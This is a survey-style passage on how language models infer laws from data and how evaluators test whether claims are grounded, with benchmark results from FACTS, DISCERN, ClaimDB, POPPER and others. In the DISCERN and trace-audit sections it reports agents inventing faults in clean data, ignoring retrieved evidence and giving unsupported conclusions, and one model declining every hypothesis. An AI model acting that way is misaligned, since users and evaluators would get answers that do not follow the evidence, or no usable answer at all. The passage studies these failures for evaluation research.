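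Here the models did not successfully apply a textbook law that was right, whereas GPT-4.1, in the altered gravity test, used a textbook law that its readings contradicted. The evidence is thin because it covers only five systems and three models from 2025, and writing out 450 numbers can cause errors unrelated to physics. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa addresses only whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, and leaves open whether they can.

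### Kepler's law instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure partly to the form in which it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the order of the bins only roughly. Without a precise representation of positions, the network can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to calculate the force.

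They trained new networks that received positions as ordinary numbers, with noise added to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions a network could use and checked whether a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce the force or the shape of the ellipse. The table shows the accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
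|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two successive positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that is needed to predict the next step with Newton's law. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it. The networks with longer histories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose a network by its predictions would therefore have picked one that represented the force less accurately.

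Kepler's laws are true of these elliptical orbits, and the positions support them. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the paper, Liu argues that several theories can fit one task equally well and that only more varied observations can distinguish them. The post's example is kinetic energy. Newton's formula, ½mv², and Einstein's differ by less than one part in 100 million at 30 km/s, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun. At half the speed of light, Einstein's gives 24 per cent more. For planets, the equivalent would be a system in which several bodies pull strongly on one another, so that their paths are not ellipses but Newton's law still applies.

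The reply does not show that Vafa and colleagues' network had learned Kepler's laws, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, in which the star always had the same mass. And a network does not necessarily use every quantity that researchers can read out of it. Repeating the original test on the two-position network, with a few correct forces and then a search with PySR, would show whether it can apply the force to a new task.

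Even then, researchers would be looking for a law they already knew. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they must know in advance which quantities to look for, and that the network does not output an equation. An earlier network did yield Newton's law of gravitation, as Vafa and colleagues note, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

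## How do evaluators test whether a stated inference is grounded in the material supplied?

Evaluators break the answer into individual claims and compare each one with the observations supplied. This works well when a sentence or row of data states the claim, but less well for a law, which also covers cases that no row records. So they also use other tests, such as changing an observation to see whether the answer changes.

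### Checking one claim at a time

No standard procedure exists, but the checks that researchers use fit together as five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could each be wrong on their own. "The period depends on length and not on mass" is two claims.
2. Label where each claim comes from. It is *observed* if it repeats a reading, *inferred* if it follows from the readings, *recalled* if it comes from background knowledge, and *assumed* if it has no source at all.
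3. Find the observations that the claim rests on.
4. Decide whether those observations support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. Compare the claim's stated scope and confidence with what the observations cover.

*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system in which a language model first breaks each sentence into claims. A second request then replaces vague references with names, since nobody can check "it has no effect" without knowing what "it" is.

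When a model draws an inference from its own notes, evaluators need to check both that the notes support the inference and that they match the source. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents a system that reviews research papers and logs the evidence it finds. Two people checked 120 of its criticisms, taken from reviews of 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3 per cent of the criticisms, but only 87.2 per cent of those entries were faithful to the paper. One common fault was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. A grader who compares an answer only with the model's notes will miss such errors.

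Evaluators also need a firm rule for distinguishing claims the material contradicts from claims it leaves open. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its judge model to answer "not enough info" whenever the table lacks the data, and never to treat missing data as a refutation. It also instructs the judge not to let an unverifiable side clause override a supported main claim. That may be sensible for everyday statements, but it would let a law with a well-supported square root pass the check even if its mass term is unsupported. Splitting the answer into separate claims before judging it prevents this.

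### Three answers about the pendulums

Suppose three models receive the four pendulum timings and answer as follows:

- Answer A: "For these lengths, the period is about 2.0√L."
- Answer B: "The period is 2π√(L/g), as the data show."
- Answer C: "The period is 2.006√L × (1 + 0.05/m), with m in grams, because air resistance slows a light bob more."

| Answer | Claim | Source | Verdict from the four timings |
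|---|---|---|---|
| A | The period grows as the square root of length | Inferred | Supported |
| A | The constant is about 2.0 | Inferred | Supported |
| B | The period grows as the square root of length | Inferred | Supported |
| B | The constant is 2π/√g | Recalled | Left open |
| B | The data show the whole formula | Assumed | False, because they leave the constant's make-up open |
| C | The period grows as the square root of length | Inferred | Supported |
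| C | A lighter bob is slower, by the factor 1 + 0.05/m | Assumed | Left open |
| C | Air resistance is the cause | Recalled | Left open |

Answer A also passes the check on scope. Dividing each period by the square root of the length gives 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.01. Even if the parabola that also fits the timings were the true law, the ratio would stay between 1.94 and 2.05 over the measured range, so the timings support both "about 2.0" and "for these lengths".

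The fault in answer B is in its last four words. The answer would pass if it said "The timings give a constant of about 2.0, which agrees with the textbook value 2π/√g", because that wording separates what the model inferred from what it recalled.

Answer C reproduces all four timings to the last digit. At one metre, its mass term makes the 50 g bob 0.0015 s slower than the 200 g bob. The stopwatch can't detect that difference, so the timings neither support nor contradict the term. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.05, the difference would be 0.03 s and the two equal readings would contradict the term, so the verdict on a term can depend on its size.

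A grader who marks only truth and one who marks only grounding would disagree on most of these answers. The last row of the next table uses the altered readings given at the start, in which the period is proportional to length.

| Answer | Truth only | Grounding only |
|---|---|---|
| A: about 2.0√L | Accepts | Accepts |
| B: 2π√(L/g), "as the data show" | Accepts | Rejects |
| C: with air resistance | Probably accepts | Rejects |
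| 2L, from the altered readings | Rejects | Accepts |

The truth grader might accept answer C because the surrounding air does lengthen a real pendulum's period very slightly, and more for a light bob than for a heavy one of the same size. The grounding grader would give full marks to "The periods ranged from 1.00 s to 3.01 s" because the statement is grounded, even though it doesn't answer the question.

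### Checkers built for documents

Most automatic checks come from a related task, in which a model must answer questions about a document without adding anything of its own. The best-known test of this is Google's FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each prompt combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then read the response. A response counts as accurate only if every claim either has support in the prompt or needs none. The judges also fail responses that avoid the question, including the answer that only lists the range of periods.

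Another test in the same suite asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
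| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Better recall did not make models' answers more grounded in the document. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower for grounding, and o3 recalled nearly twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored about half as high for grounding.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models infer laws, because the prompt writers had instructions to avoid mathematical and logical reasoning. The test measures whether a model adds facts that the document lacks, not whether its conclusions follow from the facts that the document contains. It also gives one verdict for the whole response, so answers B and C would fail just as an answer with no support would.

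### How reliable are the judges?

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses. People rated 252 of these as grounded and 68 as ungrounded (counts calculated from the published percentages). The next table shows the results for the two judges they chose and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three judges in the first version of the test.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Overall agreement with people |
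|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often because it judged almost every response to be grounded, and most were. A judge that called every response grounded would have agreed with people 78.8 per cent of the time, more often than either judge that Cheng and colleagues chose. They chose those judges using a measure that gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded responses.

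The change of judges probably lowered the scores. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a top score of 83.6 per cent on the first version, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second version uses the same prompts, but its top score is 74.2 per cent. The new judges' errors may also limit the highest possible score. If they wrongly failed grounded responses at the rates above, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a model whose responses were never grounded would score about 42 per cent. Two models scored less than that, so the error rates must vary between models, though failures for avoiding the question could explain some of the difference.

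Researchers often correct for agreement by luck with *Cohen's κ* (kappa),

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-5 agreed with people on 0.716 of the responses, against 0.581 expected by chance, so κ is (0.716 − 0.581)/(1 − 0.581), or 0.32. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 0.31.

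Judge models have done much better at assessing scientific laws. For SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the majority view of five experts on 135 items. The κ values were 0.82 for scientific validity, 0.84 for the structure of a law and 0.77 for whether a model had recalled a formula. The task favours these judges, because a SciLaws-Bench judge checks one stated requirement at a time and can run the formula, whereas a FACTS judge has to find any unsupported claim in a long response. The κ for structure also gives partial credit for near misses. The comparison still suggests that a judge does better with a narrow question and a way to compute the answer.

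Another approach is to train a small model only to decide whether a text supports a statement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes one such model, HHEM, which the company Vectara has used to rank language models since 2023. Because HHEM and similar detectors have limitations, Vectara added FaithJudge, a judge model given examples of unsupported statements that people have marked.

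### Claims that no single row states

Document checkers mostly look for a passage with the same meaning as the claim, but many claims about data have no such passage. For example, "Most reviews are positive" may be true of a thousand reviews without appearing in any of them. To check it, someone has to judge every review and count the positive ones.

Lee and colleagues built Evergreen to check claims such as "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality". It translates each claim into a database query. For this claim, a language model reads each review and marks whether it complains about service. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, then counts the complaints at each location and checks that every count is at least two.

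The test of Evergreen used 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer support, half of them ungrounded. The main measure was F1, which is high only when a checker catches most of the ungrounded claims and raises few false alarms. Evergreen reached 0.94 with a strong model, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. A judge model that read the data directly failed when there were too many relevant reviews for it to take in at once. It also tended to reject exact figures, such as a correct count of 776 customers who complained about drivers. An agent that searched for relevant records found them but estimated totals from a sample.

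The test is small, and its design favours Evergreen. Nobody could read every record for every claim, so Lee and colleagues treated the verdicts of a more thorough version of their own system as correct. In that version, three strong models voted on each record. One author checked 104 sampled decisions without seeing the votes and agreed with 98.1 per cent of them.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 smaller or cheaper models. Each claim came with a database, averaging 4.6 million records, that the models could query up to 20 times. They had to classify the claim as entailed by the data, contradicted by it or impossible to settle from it. Seventeen models were right less than 55 per cent of the time, and the best, GPT-5 mini, was right 82.7 per cent of the time.

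The models handled the open verdict worst, and they erred in opposite directions. GPT-5 mini almost never called a claim open when it was not, but it gave a definite verdict on 22 per cent of the claims that the data left open. Qwen3 8B recognised 94 per cent of those claims, but more than half of the claims it called open were not. In a check of laws, a judge like GPT-5 mini would sometimes count the air-resistance term as supported or contradicted when the data leave it open, and one like Qwen3 8B would sometimes call the square root open when the data support it.

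A checker of this kind can test part of a law. To test the statement "every period lies within 0.01 s of 2.01√L", a query can compute the difference for each pendulum. A single larger difference would refute the statement, so the query could stop at that row and cite it. The statement holds for the four timings.

But the query can't establish the law. Lee and colleagues define a claim over a fixed, finite set of records, whereas a law also predicts what an unrecorded pendulum would do. Answer C passes the same query. ClaimDB's examples of claims that a database can't settle include statements about what would have happened, such as how a city's school enrolment would have changed if the city had opened a new campus. "A 4.00 m pendulum would take about 4.0 s" has the same form, and the purpose of a law is to let us make such statements.

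### What other tests can detect

The remaining tests change something about the task and observe what happens to the answer. Each can detect some errors and miss others.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null data | Removes the relation | A regularity reported where there is none | A false term added to a real law |
| Altered law | Changes the law behind the data | A remembered law that the data contradict | A remembered term too small to affect the data |
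| Masked names | Hides what the columns mean | Reliance on recognising the problem | Whether the model used the names for recall or for legitimate help |
| No data | Withholds every observation | Answers that memory alone can supply | Whether a model that has data uses them |
| Changed observation | Changes or removes a decisive reading | A claim that doesn't depend on its supposed evidence | Dependence spread over many readings |
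| Held-out data | Tests predictions on new cases | A formula that fits only the cases supplied | A true law from memory, or a false term with little effect |
| Intervention | Sets a quantity to a chosen value | A correlation reported as a cause | Effects of quantities nobody changed |
| Expert rubric | Compares the explanation with an expert's list | Good predictions with a wrong explanation | A right explanation that the evidence didn't support |

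Earlier tests with null data, altered laws and masked names caught real failures, but they don't show which observation a claim rests on. To find that out, an evaluator has to change the observation itself. For example, the evaluator could change the third pendulum's period from 2.01 s to 2.21 s, so that the two one-metre pendulums have different periods. If the model's answer is still that mass makes no difference, that answer isn't based on those measurements.

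Removing the third pendulum is a subtler test. No two of the remaining pendulums would differ only in mass, so the claim about mass would depend on the square-root form being right, and a careful answer would state it less confidently. No published benchmark of law-finding seems to remove a single reading like this. Theologitis and colleagues ran a cruder test by taking away GPT-5 mini's access to the database. Its accuracy fell from 82.7 to 36.7 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so its earlier answers depended on the data.

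Expert rubrics can resemble a grader that checks only whether an answer is true. Wiemann and colleagues compare an agent's explanation with a description of how the simulated world works, so an agent that guessed correctly would score as well as one whose experiments supported its answer. Their simulator also has a mode that picks the particles' starting conditions at random, which allows the agent's choice of experiments to be tested separately. Open models performed about as well with random experiments as with ones they chose themselves, which suggests that their choices added little evidence.

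### When new data confirm the wrong claim

Held-out data can support a causal claim that an intervention would overturn. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, give an example with three quantities. P varies freely, Z follows P closely, and both affect Y:

Z = P + small noise

Y = 2Z − 3P + small noise.

In passive observations, when Z rises by 1, P also rises by about 1, so Y changes by about 2 − 3 = −1. The correlation between Z and Y is about −0.95, so the formula "Y falls by 1 when Z rises by 1" would predict any number of new passive observations well. But if an experimenter raises Z by 1 and P doesn't change, Y rises by 2.

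The observations support the claim that Z and Y move in opposite directions, but not the claim that raising Z lowers Y, which a model could easily write in the same sentence. If the data include P, a model can recover the correct effect by taking P into account, as Nee and colleagues do. If P is latent, only the intervention exposes the mistake. The example is a test for future use, and Nee and colleagues report no results for language models.

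As with the 4.00 m pendulum, the choice of test value matters. Nee and colleagues compare Y = x with Y = x/(1 + x), which are nearly the same when x is small. They differ by 0.5 at x = 1 but by only 0.0024 at x = 0.05. If the readings are equally noisy, telling the two laws apart at x = 0.05 takes about 44,000 times as many readings as at x = 1. A law can therefore pass many tests at small x without gaining much support over its rival.

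### Planting changes in real data

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to real biological datasets, using 203 tasks and eight main models. Some tasks contain a planted fault, such as contaminated measurements. Others are clean controls with the same instructions, so the agent can't tell from the prompt whether there is a fault.

In one analysis task, the agent has to find regions of DNA that carry a chemical mark. The software's default setting is for narrow peaks, but this mark spreads over broad regions. With that setting, the program runs without an error and its result looks complete, but it breaks up the regions and underestimates their total size. The agent's conclusion would then be wrong even if every number it reported matched the software's output.

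The agents often invented faults. They correctly accepted the clean data in only 19 of 64 trials. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Inventing a fault is like finding a pattern in random numbers, since the material supports neither. But real datasets can contain flaws that nobody planted, so some of the complaints may have been valid.

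The agent did not always change its conclusions when it noticed a real fault. It got full marks for recognising the problem in 425 evaluations of faulty analyses, but in 126 of these it got only half marks for making its conclusions reflect the problem. Step five of the claim-by-claim procedure is meant to catch this failure, since a claim may be sound but stated too broadly or too confidently.

In one example, two chemical signals appeared around the same gene, and DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a mechanism that required them to overlap at the gene's starting region. Judge models reviewing the hypothesis pointed out that one of the measurements covered a much wider stretch of DNA, so the data did not establish an overlap. DeepSeek then narrowed its claim and proposed an experiment to test for the overlap.

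DISCERN also includes a form of the changed-observation test. The evaluators first ask an agent what it expects, for instance whether a gene's activity raises or lowers the risk of a disease. They then give it evidence that points the other way. Sometimes the real data already contradict the agent's expectation. In other cases, the evaluators reverse a known relationship and recompute the supporting statistics to keep the evidence consistent.

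Kimi K3 submitted a hypothesis based on the supplied evidence in 92.3 per cent of these cases, while GPT-6 Astra always declined to propose one. Declining can be reasonable when surprising results might come from a faulty analysis, and Astra often explained what was wrong with the evidence. But if an agent declines every time, the evaluator cannot tell whether its conclusions would follow the evidence. In separate tasks on nuclear decay, Astra did follow evidence that conflicted with its expectations, so its caution varied by field.

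### Auditing the reasoning itself

An agent can give an answer that looks grounded without using the evidence it collected. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a sample of 626 traces, the written records of agents working on problems such as identifying dissolved metals and working out hidden circuits. The traces came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

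Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each trace into a diagram by marking every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, change of belief and final commitment, then linking them with relations such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored. The agent ignored some evidence in 68 per cent of traces and left at least one hypothesis untested in 53 per cent. In 26 per cent, the agent revised a belief after evidence had refuted it.

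The 68 per cent is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that collects more results has more chances to leave one out. This may be why the figure was 81 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the most tools and performed best, and 35 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Ignored evidence was also most common in routine tasks such as running a simulation, where some outputs may need no response.

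Similarly, the 26 per cent doesn't mean that agents kept a refuted belief in the other 74 per cent of traces, because many of those may have contained no refutation. The more direct measure of the failure is the share of traces with a contradiction that the agent left unresolved, which ranged from 8 to 24 per cent depending on the model. That is still high for work presented as scientific.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the labelling. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with one another 92.6 per cent of the time, yet κ, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.067. Both figures can be right, because two experts who each approved a random 96 per cent of the labels would agree 92.3 per cent of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure, which gives 0.853, but it fixes chance agreement at 50 per cent and so only rescales the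 raw percentage. It is reassuring that the experts accepted nearly all the labels, but their agreement is little evidence that they would recognise the same mistakes.

The reported checks also cover labels and links that the annotating model produced. If that model overlooked a link, the evidence would count as ignored, and checking the existing links would not reveal the error. This matters most for the 68 per cent figure, which counts missing links.

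A trace may also omit steps that affected the answer. The planning agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses, without writing down a belief and revising it. It may have changed its view without recording the change. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, lists established measures of whether a cited source supports a claim, but finds no agreed measure of whether a trace is complete.

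An agent's trace, even an incomplete one, can show whether a wrong answer came from missing evidence or from evidence the agent retrieved but didn't use. *DRNOISE* (2026) examines three runs in which GPT-5.4 answered a question wrongly after the evaluators added misleading documents, though it had answered the same question correctly from clean ones. In one run, the agent stopped searching before it found the records that would have settled the conflict. In the other two, it gave the false answer even though its searches had returned a record that refuted it. One of these two was a question about choosing a supplier, and the agent had also retrieved a certificate for the correct company. The runs were hand-picked, so they don't show how often either failure happens.

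## What makes models invent fewer laws?

Telling a model that it may answer "random" cut wrong rules for random number lists by more than two thirds. This is the simplest remedy and one of the most effective. Other remedies hand part of the work to ordinary software, make the model test its guesses, or add further instructions to the prompt.

A remedy that reduces invented laws can also make a model miss real ones. For example, a model that never states a law avoids inventing any, but it is useless for finding real ones. Few studies measure both invented and missed laws. Most report how often a system finds the right answer or how well its formulas predict, and it is hard to tell from either measure how many unsupported terms the formulas contain.

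### Letting software choose the formula

In LLM-SR, the language model writes the structure of every equation. In LLM-PySR, the system presented in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model only guides the search. It reads the description of the variables and proposes which to use, how to transform them, which operators to allow and how complex a formula may be. PySR then searches for formulas within those limits, and fixed numerical rules based on error, complexity and stability determine which formulas are kept. A final step deletes any part of the formula that can be removed without making the predictions worse, so it would remove a mass term from the square-root law for pendulums.

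Xie and colleagues compared six systems on 74 of the Feynman equations, with GPT-5.1 as the language model. The table gives the average share of test predictions within 10 per cent of the true value, and the average number of tokens used per equation.

| System | Accurate predictions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-PySR | 95.8% | 91,000 |
| LLM-PySR, but the model decides which formulas survive | 95.2% | 103,000 |
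| PySR alone | 92.2% | none |
| LLM-PySR, but the model writes the equations | 89.2% | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR, a similar system | 66.5% | 2,835,000 |

LLM-PySR used about 4 per cent as many tokens as LLM-SR. Its gain in accuracy is less certain, because it led PySR alone by only 3.6 points and results varied so much between equations that most of these averages are uncertain by two or three points. Letting the model decide which formulas to keep made almost no difference.

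Choosing among the candidates mattered more on one of seven harder equations, an oscillator, where the model chose poorly. In SciLaws-Bench, models also often submitted a worse formula than the best one they had tried. On the seven equations, systems in which the model wrote the formulas were nearly perfect on some familiar forms but failed on bacterial growth and on how a material stretches under load.

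These results are only indirect evidence about invented laws. The scores measure how accurate the predictions are, and GPT-5.1 has almost certainly seen the Feynman equations in training. Xie and colleagues charted the true and spurious terms in each system's formulas for only two equations. Charting them for all the equations would show whether the division of labour reduces invention.

The cost in missed laws is easier to describe. If the model rules out something that the law needs, PySR can't find the law. Xie and colleagues call this cost *pruning bias*:

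pruning bias = lowest error possible within the model's limits − lowest error possible without them.

Suppose the model limits PySR to addition and multiplication for the pendulums. PySR then can't produce the true law, which needs a square root, but it can still produce the false one, the parabola that also fits the timings. Narrower limits help only if they reduce searching and overfitting enough to outweigh this bias.

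LLM-PySR also produced a law for the life of lithium-ion batteries. If d is the largest drop in the discharge curve between the 10th and 100th charging cycles, in ampere-hours, then

log₁₀(life in cycles) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|.

On 40 batteries kept for testing, the typical error was about 19 per cent. The formula describes two straight lines that meet at d = 0.0411, with a slope of −14.0 before that point and −5.1 after it. Xie and colleagues interpret the meeting point as the boundary between mild and severe early degradation. But a smooth curve that gradually flattens might fit just as well, so the formula's accuracy doesn't show that a boundary exists.

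### Choosing whole sets of terms

Systems like LLM-SR show the model its best earlier equations and ask it to improve on them. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) tested whether this helps with the same number of model calls for every method. On problems from LLM-SRBench, the model succeeded in 16 of 75 runs when the prompt included earlier equations, and also in 16 when it started fresh for every proposal. It succeeded in 11 when told to combine the best parts of several equations.

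Li therefore uses the model only as a source of terms. His method, PTB-Search, collects 100 independent proposals, splits them into terms and adds standard mathematical building blocks to the pool. An ordinary program then searches the pool for the set of up to six terms that together best fit the training data. The method succeeded in 50 of the 75 runs, although Li had also used those problems to design it.

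The larger test ran Llama 3.1 8B three times on each of the 239 problems. Li gave several selection methods the same pools of terms. The full versions of the methods that scored whole sets of terms solved the problem in 165 to 169 of the 717 runs, compared with 74 to 78 for the methods that scored terms one at a time.

Scoring terms one at a time can fail, as the pendulum example shows. Suppose the pool contains a constant, L, L² and √L. The timings cover only three lengths, so any three of these terms can fit them exactly. If a program fits all four, removing any one and refitting the rest doesn't raise the error, so even √L seems not to matter. Comparing sets of terms is more useful, because √L alone fits within the stopwatch's error with one coefficient, while the parabola needs three.

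Comparing sets still doesn't solve underdetermination. In one problem Li examines, many sets fitted the training data almost equally well, but their errors outside the range of that data differed by a factor of about 100,000. The two best sets had the same score and differed by one term.

PTB-Search's formulas can also predict well with the wrong structure. It met the accuracy standard on every materials science problem within the training range, yet almost none of its unsimplified formulas matched the true one. Li reasonably argues that a sum of fitted terms will nearly always fail a test for a compact formula. But a reader who wants to know what the data support still gets a long sum whose terms may mean nothing. Li's result is therefore strong evidence that PTB-Search improves prediction, but only weak evidence that it invents fewer terms.

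Li also examined why PTB-Search missed laws. In 53 per cent of the failed runs with Llama, the pool contained terms that could have solved the problem, but the program chose others. In 41 per cent, the pool lacked a necessary term. Adding the language model's terms to the standard building blocks raised the number of problems solved from 35 to 50 on the 75 development runs. On 90 runs with problems that Li had kept aside, the number solved fell from 24 to 23, though the typical error halved.

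### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

Better selection can't help if all the observations agree with a false law. The model then needs an observation that could contradict that law. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people look for such observations. In Peter Wason's *2-4-6 task*, a player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule. The player proposes other triples, hears whether each one follows the rule, and announces the rule when ready.

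Many players guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but it would also be yes if the rule were wider. The real rule is any three increasing numbers. A player can learn that the guess is too narrow by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 3, 7, 20, which also gets a yes. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

Testing cases outside the guess isn't always the best strategy. If a player guesses "any increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", every triple outside the guess gets a no, so these tests can't show that the guess is too broad. The player has to try a triple that fits the guess but breaks the rule, such as 1, 5, 9. Similarly, someone who thinks the pendulum law holds only for bobs up to 200 g should test a heavier one, but someone who thinks T = 2.01√L holds everywhere should test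 it in places the claim already covers, such as the Moon.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model set-ups on a version of the game, counting a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. They also adapted two techniques that help people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model picks a property of its last triple and builds a new triple with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, it looks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The table gives the average percentage of games in which the model found the rule, calculated from the published results.

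| Prompt | Six set-ups with reasoning | Five without |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42 | 19 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55 | 25 |
| Dual-Goal | 57 | 13 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, but this matches only the set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, one technique helped slightly and the other made results worse. The share of tests that contradict the current guess also doesn't fully explain how often a model finds the rule. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B ran 0.14 such tests for each test that fitted its guess, compared with 0.50 without reasoning, yet it found the rule in 41 per cent of games instead of 33.

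*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, because models have probably read about the original task. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", guess "vertebrates", and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2 won the most, 75 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 12 per cent. Models that more often tested items that didn't fit their guess tended to win more games (a rank correlation of 0.78). The researchers designed the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, which favours that strategy.

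The models also invented rules, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2 considered at least one rule about spelling or wording in 92 per cent of the games it lost, and GLM-5 did so in 98 per cent. But a lost game runs for all 20 turns, which gives the model more time to consider strange rules, so these rules may be a result of losing as well as a cause.

Both studies show that models can find more rules if they look for counterexamples, but neither shows that models invent fewer. A wrong guess doesn't end the game in either study, and Jhaveri and colleagues count a game as solved if any guess along the way was right. Every game also has a rule, so neither study tests whether models invent one where none exists. A study could measure invention directly by adding games with random answers and ending each game when the model first announces a rule.

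### Adding up evidence from several tests

Chance results can also mislead a model that keeps testing. Researchers often summarise a test with a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. If they test each effect once and accept those with a p-value below 0.05, they will wrongly accept about 5 per cent of the effects that don't exist. Repeated testing raises this rate. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), checking the data 100 times during each study produced false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies.

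Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER to deal with this problem. A language model takes a hypothesis, such as "this gene regulates that protein", and works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is false. A second agent tests that consequence on data and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value, p, into an *e-value*:

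e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, this is e = 1/(2√p). A small p-value gives a large e-value, and p = 1 gives 0.5. If there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the average e-value is exactly 1. An e-value therefore works like the payout on a fair bet of 1 against the claim of no effect, and multiplying the e-values of successive tests is like betting all the winnings again. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and keep its false-positive rate at or below 10 per cent. A 5 per cent rate would require a product of 20.

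Suppose a model claims that a pendulum's period depends on the mass of its bob, and three new experiments give p-values of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.3. Someone who looked only at the second experiment might report a discovery. The corresponding e-values are 0.71, 2.5 and 0.91, and their product is 1.6, well below 10.

In an example from Huang, Jin and colleagues, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The printed totals match κ = ½, with the failed test counted as 0.5.

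| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity vary with the pathway's across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

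The product passes 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

To measure false positives, Huang, Jin and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets, which breaks the relations between the columns. The next table compares POPPER with three alternatives on hypotheses from six fields and on hypotheses about interleukin-2. Fisher's method is an older way of combining p-values. All figures are percentages.

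| Method | False accepted, six fields | True accepted, six fields | False accepted, interleukin-2 | True accepted, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 63.8 | 8.2 | 58.0 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1 | 74.1 | 26.4 | 80.0 |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4 | 61.0 | 34.0 | 89.7 |
| A coding agent without error control | 7.8 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

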